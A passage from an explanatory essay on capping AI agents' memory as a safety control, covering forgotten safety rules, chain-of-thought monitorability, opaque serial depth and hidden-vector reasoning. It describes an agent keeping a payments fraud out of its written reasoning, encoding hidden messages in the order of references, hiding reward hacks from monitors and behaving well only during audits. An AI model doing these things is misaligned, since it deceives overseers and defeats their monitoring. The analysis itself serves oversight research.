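The way a transformer reads its context offers one explanation for these results. When it processes a token, it gives every token in view a weight, and the weights add up to one. More irrelevant text can therefore leave less weight for what matters. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, express the share that goes to an important passage as

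A = R / (R + O),

where R is the total raw score of the passage's tokens and O is the total for everything else. Suppose a rule takes up 20 tokens and each has 20 times the raw score of an ordinary token, so that R is 400. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, the rule receives 29 percent of the weight. Among 100,000, it receives 0.4 percent.

Real models don't necessarily follow this pattern, because additional text also changes the scores, and a model can learn to raise the score of a passage it needs. A passage's weight also doesn't show whether the model will act on it. But the formula explains how a fact can remain in the context window and still have little effect.

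Recent models can sustain a long project with very little of their past in context. In CEO-Bench, the 500-day business simulation, the harness erased the agent's action history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only the instructions and a memory file the agent could edit. Chen and colleagues chose this method after two existing open-source harnesses failed to manage context reliably for that long.

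Each company started with one million dollars. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. None of the other 13 models finished a run above its starting balance. Even the leading models were inconsistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs. A program that followed simple fixed rules made $15.8 million.

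Poor memory is probably not the main reason for these weak results. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money, although a shorter run also gives investments less time to pay off. The successful runs show that an agent can pursue a strategy for more than a year of simulated time despite weekly erasure, as long as it can keep a file.

### What decides how much a cap costs

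These losses seem to conflict with the experiments by Belcak and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol performed almost as well under limits of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The size of the budget explains part of the difference, since the heaviest losses in AppWorld came at 4,000 tokens or fewer. But the model matters too. MiniMax-M3 did worse even with 16,000 tokens than with its full history, and the weaker models that Belcak and colleagues tested also did worse at that size.

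A model's score with full history is a poor predictor of its score with a small memory budget. On the 168 AppWorld tasks, MiniMax-M3 completed 85.7 percent with full history and Kimi-K2.7-Code completed 82.7 percent. With a 4,096-token window and OpenClaw's standard summaries, MiniMax-M3 fell to 71.4 percent and Kimi-K2.7-Code fell to 46.1 percent.

Nearly all of Kimi's loss came from the instructions for writing the summaries. To improve the instructions without changing any model's weights, Min and colleagues had MiniMax-M3 write three summaries at each of 12 compactions and checked which ones led to the fewest rejected or repeated commands. They showed the best and worst summary from each set to a model, which proposed five new versions of the instructions. They kept the version that gave the most consistent results on a separate set of tasks.

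With the new instructions and the same window, MiniMax-M3 rose from 71.4 to 77.1 percent. Kimi, for which nobody had adjusted the instructions, rose from 46.1 to 84.5 percent, slightly above its score with full history. An experimenter who tested only the standard summaries would have concluded that a 4,096-token cap cuts Kimi's success rate almost in half. A measured loss like this may come more from the summaries than from the cap, and a developer or user could remove much of it by rewriting a page of instructions.

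Good instructions cannot restore a fact that is no longer recorded anywhere, such as what the payments agent told the accountant by phone. Lost information is easier to recover in AppWorld and most programming tasks, which helps explain why truncation did so well at moderate budgets. Recovery takes time, however. With truncation, agents used the fewest tokens in AppWorld but needed many more steps on medium and hard tasks, and each run was limited to 50 steps. An agent might still finish with enough time but would fail if it faced a deadline.

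### Forgetting the rules

Forgetting might disrupt a harmful plan, but it can also make an agent lose track of the limits its user has set. Shen and colleagues tested how often agents overlook an earlier safety rule during ordinary, friendly use. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a data file but to make a backup first. The conversation turns to Kyoto, Japanese writing and architecture for 84 messages. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, which a safe agent does only after making the backup.

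The study used 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each scenario had four versions, because the conversation in between was either short or about 6,000 tokens long, and the final request either repeated the rule or left it out. The study ran each of seven models five times on all 412 test cases.

GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in about 1 percent of cases in three of the four versions, but in 12.4 percent when the conversation was long and the final request did not repeat the rule. For their main result, Shen and colleagues count a failure only if the same model, in the matching run, completed the same task safely when the request repeated the rule. By this stricter count, GPT-5.5 overlooked the rule in 11.5 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1). The rates for the other models ranged from 6.8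 percent for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model.

In these tests, the agents overlooked the rule among 6,000 tokens of small talk even though it was still in the context window, so the failures are evidence of distraction. A shorter context would help only if it removed the small talk and kept the rule. Truncating to 4,000 tokens would instead remove the rule, because it came first, and keep some of the small talk.

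Replacing the full conversation history with a summary did not solve the problem. Qwen3.5-4B's unsafe completions went from 31.1 percent with the full history to 35.3 percent with the summary, a difference small enough to be chance. The summarizer even had information about which task the user was about to resume. In ordinary use, it would have to predict which of the user's remarks might matter later.

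Even a modest risk adds up if an agent faces it repeatedly. At 11.5 percent per occasion, the chance of breaking the rule at least once reaches 91 percent after 20 occasions. If the risk per occasion shrinks over time, the cumulative chance can level off below 100 percent. With a chance of one half on the first occasion, one quarter on the second, one eighth on the third and so on, an agent has a 29 percent chance of never breaking the rule.

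Shen and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by storing the rules outside the conversation. In their system, STAR-Guard, a model checks each user message for lasting safety rules and saves any it finds. When a later request matches a saved rule, the system adds the rule to the request. A separate program then checks each action before it takes effect. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, the program makes the backup first. It blocks actions that are forbidden outright.

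With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in the test, and its safe completions rose from 76.3 to 94.0 percent. For Qwen3.5-4B, overlooked rules fell from 27.8 to 1.9 percent. The protection depends on a model recognising a rule when the user first states it, because a rule that is never stored cannot be restored.

A developer who caps an agent's memory would therefore need to exempt safety rules from the cap. Suppose the company in the payments example tells an honest agent in January never to pay a new supplier without a signed contract. If the agent has lost that instruction by June, an outside fraudster could get a false invoice paid even though the agent planned nothing.

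## Planning inside the model without written notes

Every agent described so far could write down at least a few hundred tokens. An agent that couldn't write anything would have to plan within a single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers, using only its activations as working memory.

### How far one forward pass can go

Each layer can use only the results of lower layers, whether from the current position in the text or earlier ones. A chain of results that each depend on the one before therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, even if it spans several positions. To continue the chain past the last layer, the model has to write a token and then read it back in at the first layer.

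A model can still do a great deal of work in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, each of which needs the previous total. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. A forward pass is much better suited to problems that split up like this than to problems in which every step needs the answer to the step before.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure this limit. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out between one readable output and the next, where an operation is as small as adding two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, they calculated an upper bound of

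11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. With the maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662 operations, or about 190 per layer. Many of these are just the arithmetic of summing over thousands of activations. The number of reasoning steps must be far smaller, but nobody has a settled way to count those.

According to this formula, shrinking the context window would barely reduce how much serial computation a model can do between tokens. Cutting Gemma's window from 131,072 tokens to 8,192 would remove only 80 operations, less than 1 percent. The upper bound also rises slowly with model size. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights as Gemma 3 1B, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

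Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no circuit of practical size with only a few layers of operations can solve this problem in general. The result concerns problems that grow without limit, so it does not rule out short or familiar plans. The chess model that Ruoss and colleagues trained chooses grandmaster-level moves without search because training stored the results of many searches in its weights.

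### Chain of thought as working memory

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the model's layers can carry out, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The model learned to write from human text, so it normally uses words with their usual meanings, and a person or another AI system can read this memory.

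Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may explain its reasoning on an easy question out of habit, and further training could change that habit. On a hard enough task, the model must write out its reasoning to succeed. They think that causing many of the most severe harms would involve tasks this hard, especially harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer. They leave open whether this is true of all the most severe harms.

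On this view, the limit on a forward pass hardly weakens an agent that can write, but it is still valuable because it forces long plans into text, where an overseer can find them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning can also help after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

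This argument almost reverses the case for a memory cap. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to give a machine too little working memory to plan a takeover. A developer who followed Korbak and colleagues would give it plenty of room to write but as little ability as possible to plan without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accordingly requires developers who rely on such monitoring to establish, among other things, that a model could not cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

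### What models can solve without writing

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) measured this ability by making models answer maths problems immediately, with no chain of thought, and calculated time horizons with METR's method. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it would be expected to solve half of the problems that take a person that long. The horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months across successive models. The human times are uncertain because Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high school students.

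A second test measured more directly how many dependent steps a model can complete without writing them down. One question asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing the number in between. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent. Newer models did not always improve, as Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5.

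These questions use facts that appear many times in models' training data. When researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, the models could not combine two of those facts without writing anything down, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one. An agent that has just invented a cleaning firm might therefore need to write more than these scores suggest, unless the relevant facts are already in its context.

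Many recent models do better on maths problems when the prompt adds meaningless filler before the answer. Each filler token gives the network another position at which to compute in parallel, though it adds no layers. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler.

A model may keep writing out its reasoning even when its thinking mode is turned off. With that mode disabled, Opus 4.5 solved hard maths problems by writing long comments in a Python tool and running trivial programs. An experimenter who overlooked the comments would greatly overestimate what the model could do without written notes. The same behaviour is reassuring for an overseer who reads the comments, because the reasoning is still visible.

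### Seeing a plan inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal workings, have found planning that does not appear in the text a model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes rhyming couplets. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

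Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Activation patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before it produced the first word of that second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model represented a target word in its activations and used it to select the earlier words in the line.

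Later studies disagree about how common this is. In a simpler test described in *What’s the plan?* (2026), adding a vector to a model's activations at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in small models. In *Where’s the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of many sizes from three families. In all three families, the activations at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, and this information was clearer in larger models. But replacing those activations with ones from another run showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

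The two results may be compatible. Adding a vector can show that a model is able to work towards a word researchers impose on it, but not that it normally does so. Either way, the plan concerns one word a few tokens ahead, not a sequence of dependent decisions like those in the payments fraud. Still, it shows that a model can start working towards a goal before any reader could see the goal in its text.

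### What the text may leave out

The argument from readable plans fails if the written reasoning leaves out important parts of the plan. Models sometimes reach an answer first and then write a justification. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. The explanations could not have produced the answers, because the nudges had already pushed the models towards them.

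Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete record, but they reply that tests of this kind typically use simple questions and do not separate the reasoning a model has to write out from the reasoning it only tends to write out. If the model can answer without reasoning aloud, the written reasoning is unnecessary and may play no part in producing the answer. When a problem is too long for a forward pass, the model has to do part of the computation in the written steps.

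That reply is weaker than it may seem, because the steps an agent has to write down need not include the incriminating ones. In the payments fraud, the hard part of June's work is producing a contract that agrees with everything the agent said in January. The agent might write pages of reasoning about dates, staff numbers and cleaning schedules that would look like diligent bookkeeping. An agent inclined to steal might rederive its one-sentence strategy in each forward pass, from the same invoices and approval limit, and never write it down.

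Training can also lead a model to leave some of its behaviour out of its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for one of its Gemini 4 models. In a small training run whose rewards also affected the written reasoning, researchers tracked reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring and leaves the real task undone. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

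Pressure to be brief has a similar but milder effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer tokens. Another model graded its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether the text included every step needed to reach the answer). These measures come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025). On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. A memory cap that rewarded terse reasoning could therefore make an agent harder to oversee while barely reducing its ability to plan.

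Anwar and colleagues then showed that further training can repair some of this damage. For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. A chain's reward is higher when its answer is more likely after that chain than after the others. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after three others. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, a reader learns nothing about it from the reasoning, and the reward is zero. A separate penalty for changing which answers follow a given chain discourages the model from inventing a private code to raise its score.

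This recovered 56 percent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the token savings. The method makes reasoning more informative about what a model will do, but not necessarily about why. For example, a chain of thought could perfectly predict a 380-dollar invoice from a cleaning firm without revealing the theft, because the invoice looks the same whether the firm is real or fake.

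### The growth of unwritten reasoning

Even if hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues describe, this protects against less as models improve, because a task that once required pages of reasoning may later fit into a single forward pass. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model, the network before any fine-tuning, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so nearly every developer tries to reduce it. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The pseudonymous draganover (2026) gathered further evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought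 monitorability*.

Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 base models, tested on text from its codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Extending Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time would put the horizon without writing at around nine minutes by December 2026. If the link between perplexity and this horizon holds, the best models have probably passed nine minutes.

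Defenders of the argument can point out that reasoning with text is improving even faster. METR's horizon for agents that can write has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, while Greenblatt's has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The two measures use different tasks, so their ratio means little, but the longest plans that agents can carry out still depend heavily on writing. Safety, however, depends on whether the planning a model can do without writing is enough for a particular harm. A person could think of the payments fraud in a few minutes, so a model with a nine-minute horizon might devise it without writing anything down, though it would still need records to carry it out.

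Released models already write out less of their reasoning. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but said this was unintentional. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) attributes the change mainly to a stronger model making fewer mistakes and having to backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and nobody takes this as evidence that Sol is hiding its reasoning. That is a fair defence of Astra's design, but overseers still have less to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

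### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The limit on unwritten reasoning comes from the standard transformer's design, which a developer could change. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a 100-layer model ran half of its layers four times, each token would pass through 250 layers (50 + 4 × 50). Looping adds depth, but each full pass through the model still ends in a token.

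A model that reasons in hidden vectors can do much more computation without written notes. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B produced 1,000 of these vectors before it answered, and nobody could read them, the upper bound on its opaque depth would rise from 11,662 operations to about 11.7 million. Each vector can also hold far more information than a token, so the model would gain working memory too.

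Whether a design crosses this line depends on which intermediate steps people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. The model's opaque depth is up to 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the information passed between rounds is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third of its value.

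Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a model's outputs count as readable, which developers can apply before training. An output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand, and if nobody has since added outputs without such an origin or modified the model to use the old ones as a code. By this rule, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly, mostly in line with their number of layers. The rule deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, even when this training makes the reasoning illegible, so a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

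In September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra used looped layers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, in which they asked developers to weigh the effect of new architectures on monitoring. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

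*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests that if hidden-vector models become common, overseers might train a second model to translate the vectors into text. Sheffield and colleagues would not count such a translation as readable if training had optimised it to encode the vectors. Words chosen to let a network reconstruct its activations may not mean what they appear to mean.

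If the vectors could be stored, a long plan would never have to become text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that opaque depth has no fixed limit once a model can repeatedly save unreadable activations, read them back and work on them. The payments agent could then keep its scheme in a file of numbers from January to June, and its written notes would contain only the bookkeeping.

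## What an effective cap would have to restrict

Anything an agent can write to and later read can serve as its memory. Capping only the context window leaves most agents with several other places to keep a plan, and Schuurmans's proof about external memory implies that one is enough, in principle, to get around the cap.

### Where an agent can keep information

An effective cap would have to cover every place an agent can keep information for later use. The most obvious are summaries and files. An agent can also hold data in a program's variables between steps, or schedule a program to send an invoice in three weeks without having to remember it. An agent in a team can tell a colleague something and ask for it later. It may also be able to look up the emails it has sent and the orders it has placed. If its developer keeps training it on its own work, its weights also store some of its experience.

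| Place | What a restriction would achieve | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Less material in view at once, with little effect on capable agents that can reread their records | More time spent rereading, and more errors in weaker models |
| Summaries carried forward | A fresh start whenever the window fills up, if the agent has no other records | Most tasks too long for one window |
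| Files and databases | Loss of the best store for exact details, such as what the agent told an accountant | Most programming and office work |
| Programs the agent can run | No data held outside the window between steps, and no actions scheduled for later | Data analysis, software testing and automation |
| Messages to other agents | No agent can remember things on another's behalf | Most teamwork |
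| Changes to the world | No information left in emails, documents or orders for a later session to find | Nearly everything an agent is useful for |
| Weights, if learning continues | No lasting change in behaviour from experience | Improvement with practice |

The strategy and main details of the payments fraud would fit in about 1,000 tokens, so a developer could close six of these places completely and still leave the agent enough room to store them in the seventh.

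An agent's environment is the hardest source of information to restrict, and agents already rely on it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that a programming agent was as accurate with a context budget of about 50,000 tokens as with more than 120,000. It took up to twice as long with the smaller budget because it lost material it still needed and had to explore the same parts of the code again.

Restricting messages may reduce performance less than the table suggests. In *AgentSys* (2026), worker agents handle untrusted material, such as web pages and emails, and keep most of it out of the main agent's context. With this separation as the only defence, attackers who hid instructions in the material succeeded in 2.19 percent of attempts, and the separation also helped the main agent do its work. But it protects an honest main agent from outsiders, whereas a dishonest one would need very little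 information from its workers to carry out a plan, perhaps only that a $380 invoice had been sent.

Attackers can also exploit a small context window. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes attackers who chat harmlessly until the safety rules drop out of the context, and recommends pinning those rules so they stay in it.

### A research assistant with a shared document

Suppose a university group uses an AI assistant to help write a review of three water filters for village wells. Every evening, the harness deletes the assistant's context, summaries and files. The assistant can still read and edit the review, because its task requires it.

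Suppose a group forbids its AI assistant to keep anything between sessions but lets it edit a document. On Monday the assistant adds twelve studies and a comment that the sample sizes in the older trials still need checking. On Tuesday a new session reads the comment and checks them. The document gives the assistant a lasting memory that can hold as much as the document can.

If the assistant wanted to favour one manufacturer, it could leave itself an instruction in the same way, though someone in the group would probably notice. It could also hide information in choices that nobody checks. A list of 40 references can be arranged in 40! (about 2¹⁵⁹) orders, so the order alone can store 159 bits, enough for the random 40-digit code described earlier. A later session would have to know how to read the list, but sessions that run on the same weights might arrive at the same scheme independently.

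The assistant may not need to store its intention. Suppose on Monday it changes the review's criteria to exclude trials shorter than six months, which removes the worst results for its favoured filter. On Tuesday a new session finds the criteria in the document and applies them. By Friday the review recommends that filter, even if the later sessions had no preference and were only continuing the work.

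The group could close some of these channels easily. Sorting the references alphabetically with a program would erase any message encoded in their order. A person who approved every edit would notice a strange comment, but a busy researcher might well accept the six-month rule as reasonable. Restoring the original document every night would remove the rule, but it would also remove all the assistant's useful work. Even then, a researcher who began the next request with "as you suggested yesterday" would restore some of the lost information.

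### Lasting memory of events

Its use in long plans is not the only reason to restrict lasting memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) discusses episodic memory, which is memory of particular events that a person or system took part in. Remembering a trip to Paris is episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is not. DeChant expects agents with good episodic memory to be better at planning and problem solving, and describes four risks of giving agents such memory.

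The risk closest to the payments fraud is deception. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to carry out a deception in several stages it must keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. As evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. It deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad. However, the scratchpad held the model's reasoning on the task, so the result is better evidence about the effect of space for reasoning than about the effect of memory that lasts for months.

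Agents may also retain things that their users want forgotten, such as what a household robot has seen other members of the family do. They may use memories in unpredictable ways. DeChant imagines, for example, a robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, and later enters the neighbour's flat to get some because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first. Memory could also help an agent understand its own situation. An agent that remembered many safety audits could learn when they usually happen and what they cover, and behave well only during them.

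Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured some of these effects. They gave AI office assistants a growing history of harmless work and tested them at regular points with the same 40 requests, running each request both with and without memory. They counted a failure only if the assistant behaved unsafely with its memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In one kind of failure, an assistant at a medical practice used one patient's details in a reply to another.

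In two simulated offices, assistants that searched widely through their history failed on about 30 to 50 percent of requests once that history had grown long. An assistant that kept only recent exchanges often failed on 10 to 20 percent, however long its history grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so failures would be rarer in ordinary use. Shuffling the history left the rise in failures largely intact, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

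Agents that keep their memory in plain text files and can run programs showed the same trend. With up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes, they exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and software tested. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

This is good evidence for limiting lasting memory, but these failures were accidents. They support DeChant's concerns about retention and unpredictability, but don't show whether more memory makes an agent better at scheming. *The Memory Trap* (2026) likewise found that ordinary requests and correct procedures can lead to harm when an agent applies them outside their original setting. Its scripted tests do not show how often this happens in practice. It suggests storing each memory with a note of where it applies, and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered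 preference.

### Governing memory instead of shrinking it

DeChant also sees safety benefits. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so a reliable record helps people monitor it and explain its actions afterwards. An agent's memories of its own past are also unusually easy to withhold, because an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact but can find its own history only where someone has stored it.

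DeChant therefore proposes four principles: people should be able to read an agent's memories, people should be able to add and delete memories, the memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

Memories can be readable without being plain text. A compressed record would qualify if people could get accurate summaries from it and answers to their questions about any event. A file of vectors would not qualify unless people could reliably translate it.

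Users might delete a memory to protect someone's privacy or to stop an agent from repeating a harmful sequence of actions. They could also add examples of conduct to avoid. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a way to find and remove suspect memories after an agent has done harm, but warns that this method may also remove useful ones.

An agent's memories can be fully deleted only if they are stored separately from the rest of the system. Developers cannot yet reliably remove information from a model's weights, and people have sometimes recovered facts that seemed to be gone. This is a strong reason not to let a deployed agent store its experience in its weights.

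The ban on editing keeps an agent from altering its own record. If an agent's reward depends on what its memory shows, the agent may get more reward by changing the memory than by changing its behavior. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this ban and the users' freedom to edit.

The ban would also rule out methods such as MemAgent's, in which the agent rewrites its own notes. It would allow a log like GrepMem's, which the agent can only search.

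Under these principles, a developer could keep a full record for overseers and let the agent see little or none of it. This would preserve most of the monitoring benefit that a plain cap on storage would lose. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends separate controls on what an agent writes to memory, how long it stays there, what the agent can retrieve and what it must delete. None of this prevents an agent from making a long plan, and even a complete record of the payments fraud might look like ordinary bookkeeping.

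### An agent that plans only a few steps ahead

A more direct way to prevent long plans is to limit how far ahead the agent looks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a learned model of the world and a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome. At every step, the agent uses its world model to find the actions that would earn the most reward over the next N steps. It takes the first of those actions, observes the result and plans again. The agent can run indefinitely, but when it chooses an action, it ignores anything that would happen more than N steps ahead.

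Suppose such an agent can either earn one point per step by working or spend three steps building a machine that earns five points per step from then on. Over N steps, working earns N points and building the machine earns 5 × (N − 3). With N = 4, the machine is worth building because it earns five points and working earns four. With N = 3, the agent never builds it, although over 1,000 steps the machine would have earned it 4,985 points instead of 1,000.

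Holtman lists three advantages of limiting an agent's planning horizon to N steps. The agent never works on new capabilities that would be useful only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in how the reward function scores the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

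The agent can still take any harmful action that is rewarded within N steps, including tampering with the sensor that measures its reward. A short horizon also doesn't prevent every long scheme. If each small false invoice is profitable within four weeks, an agent that looks four weeks ahead will keep sending them all spring. By May, its payment history makes a larger false invoice look safe within the same horizon, so the agent sends that too and completes a months-long fraud it never planned.

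The reward function can also make an agent account for the distant future. The chess model that Ruoss and colleagues trained looks only one move ahead, but it scores each move by the estimated chance of eventually winning. If an agent's reward depended on such an estimate, it would pursue distant goals even with N = 1.

A language-model agent usually has no separate world model and no number N for a developer to lower. Its foresight is spread through its weights and the text it writes. Holtman notes that a developer could in theory train a system that has no explicit world model to imitate one of his agents, but this might take impractically long. A developer could easily instruct the agent to consider only the next week, but the agent might not follow the instruction.

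### Limits on running time and total tokens

Holtman also describes an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps. Its planning model leaves out the stopping rule, so the agent plans as though it would never stop and has no direct reason to prevent the stop. It might still have an indirect reason, for example if threatening people would help it reach its goal but the threat would work only after it had blocked the off switch. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism can reduce the risk to zero and recommends several independent ones.

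*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes that regulators consider the length of an agent's independent activity. For language models, the closest measure that developers already control is the total number of tokens an agent may use. Evidence about this measure on dangerous tasks comes mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier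 projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On a set of narrower hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

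These figures suggest that limiting total tokens would shorten an agent's plans much more reliably than limiting its context window. Limiting the window barely affected the strongest models that Belcak and colleagues tested, though the tasks were harmless.

None of AISI's tests varied memory alone. The agents used compaction, which kept the window within a fixed size while the total budget grew. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), whose main experiments covered software, mathematics and medicine, compaction triggered at 130,000 tokens in every run. The results therefore depended on the total budget, and it is unknown how a smaller window would have affected the attacks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI also could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the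 harness.

A small context window could make a token limit less strict by letting an agent take more steps. AISI's totals include the tokens a model reads, and an agent normally rereads its whole context at every step. A budget of 30 million tokens therefore allows about 300 steps with 100,000 tokens in context, but about 3,000 steps with 10,000.

The simulations were also easier than a real attack in some respects. The network had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI told the agents what to do and gave them access to the network, so they did not have to form a harmful goal or hide it for months.

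A token limit restricts honest work as much as dishonest work, because both need more tokens as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. The right limit would also change over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks.

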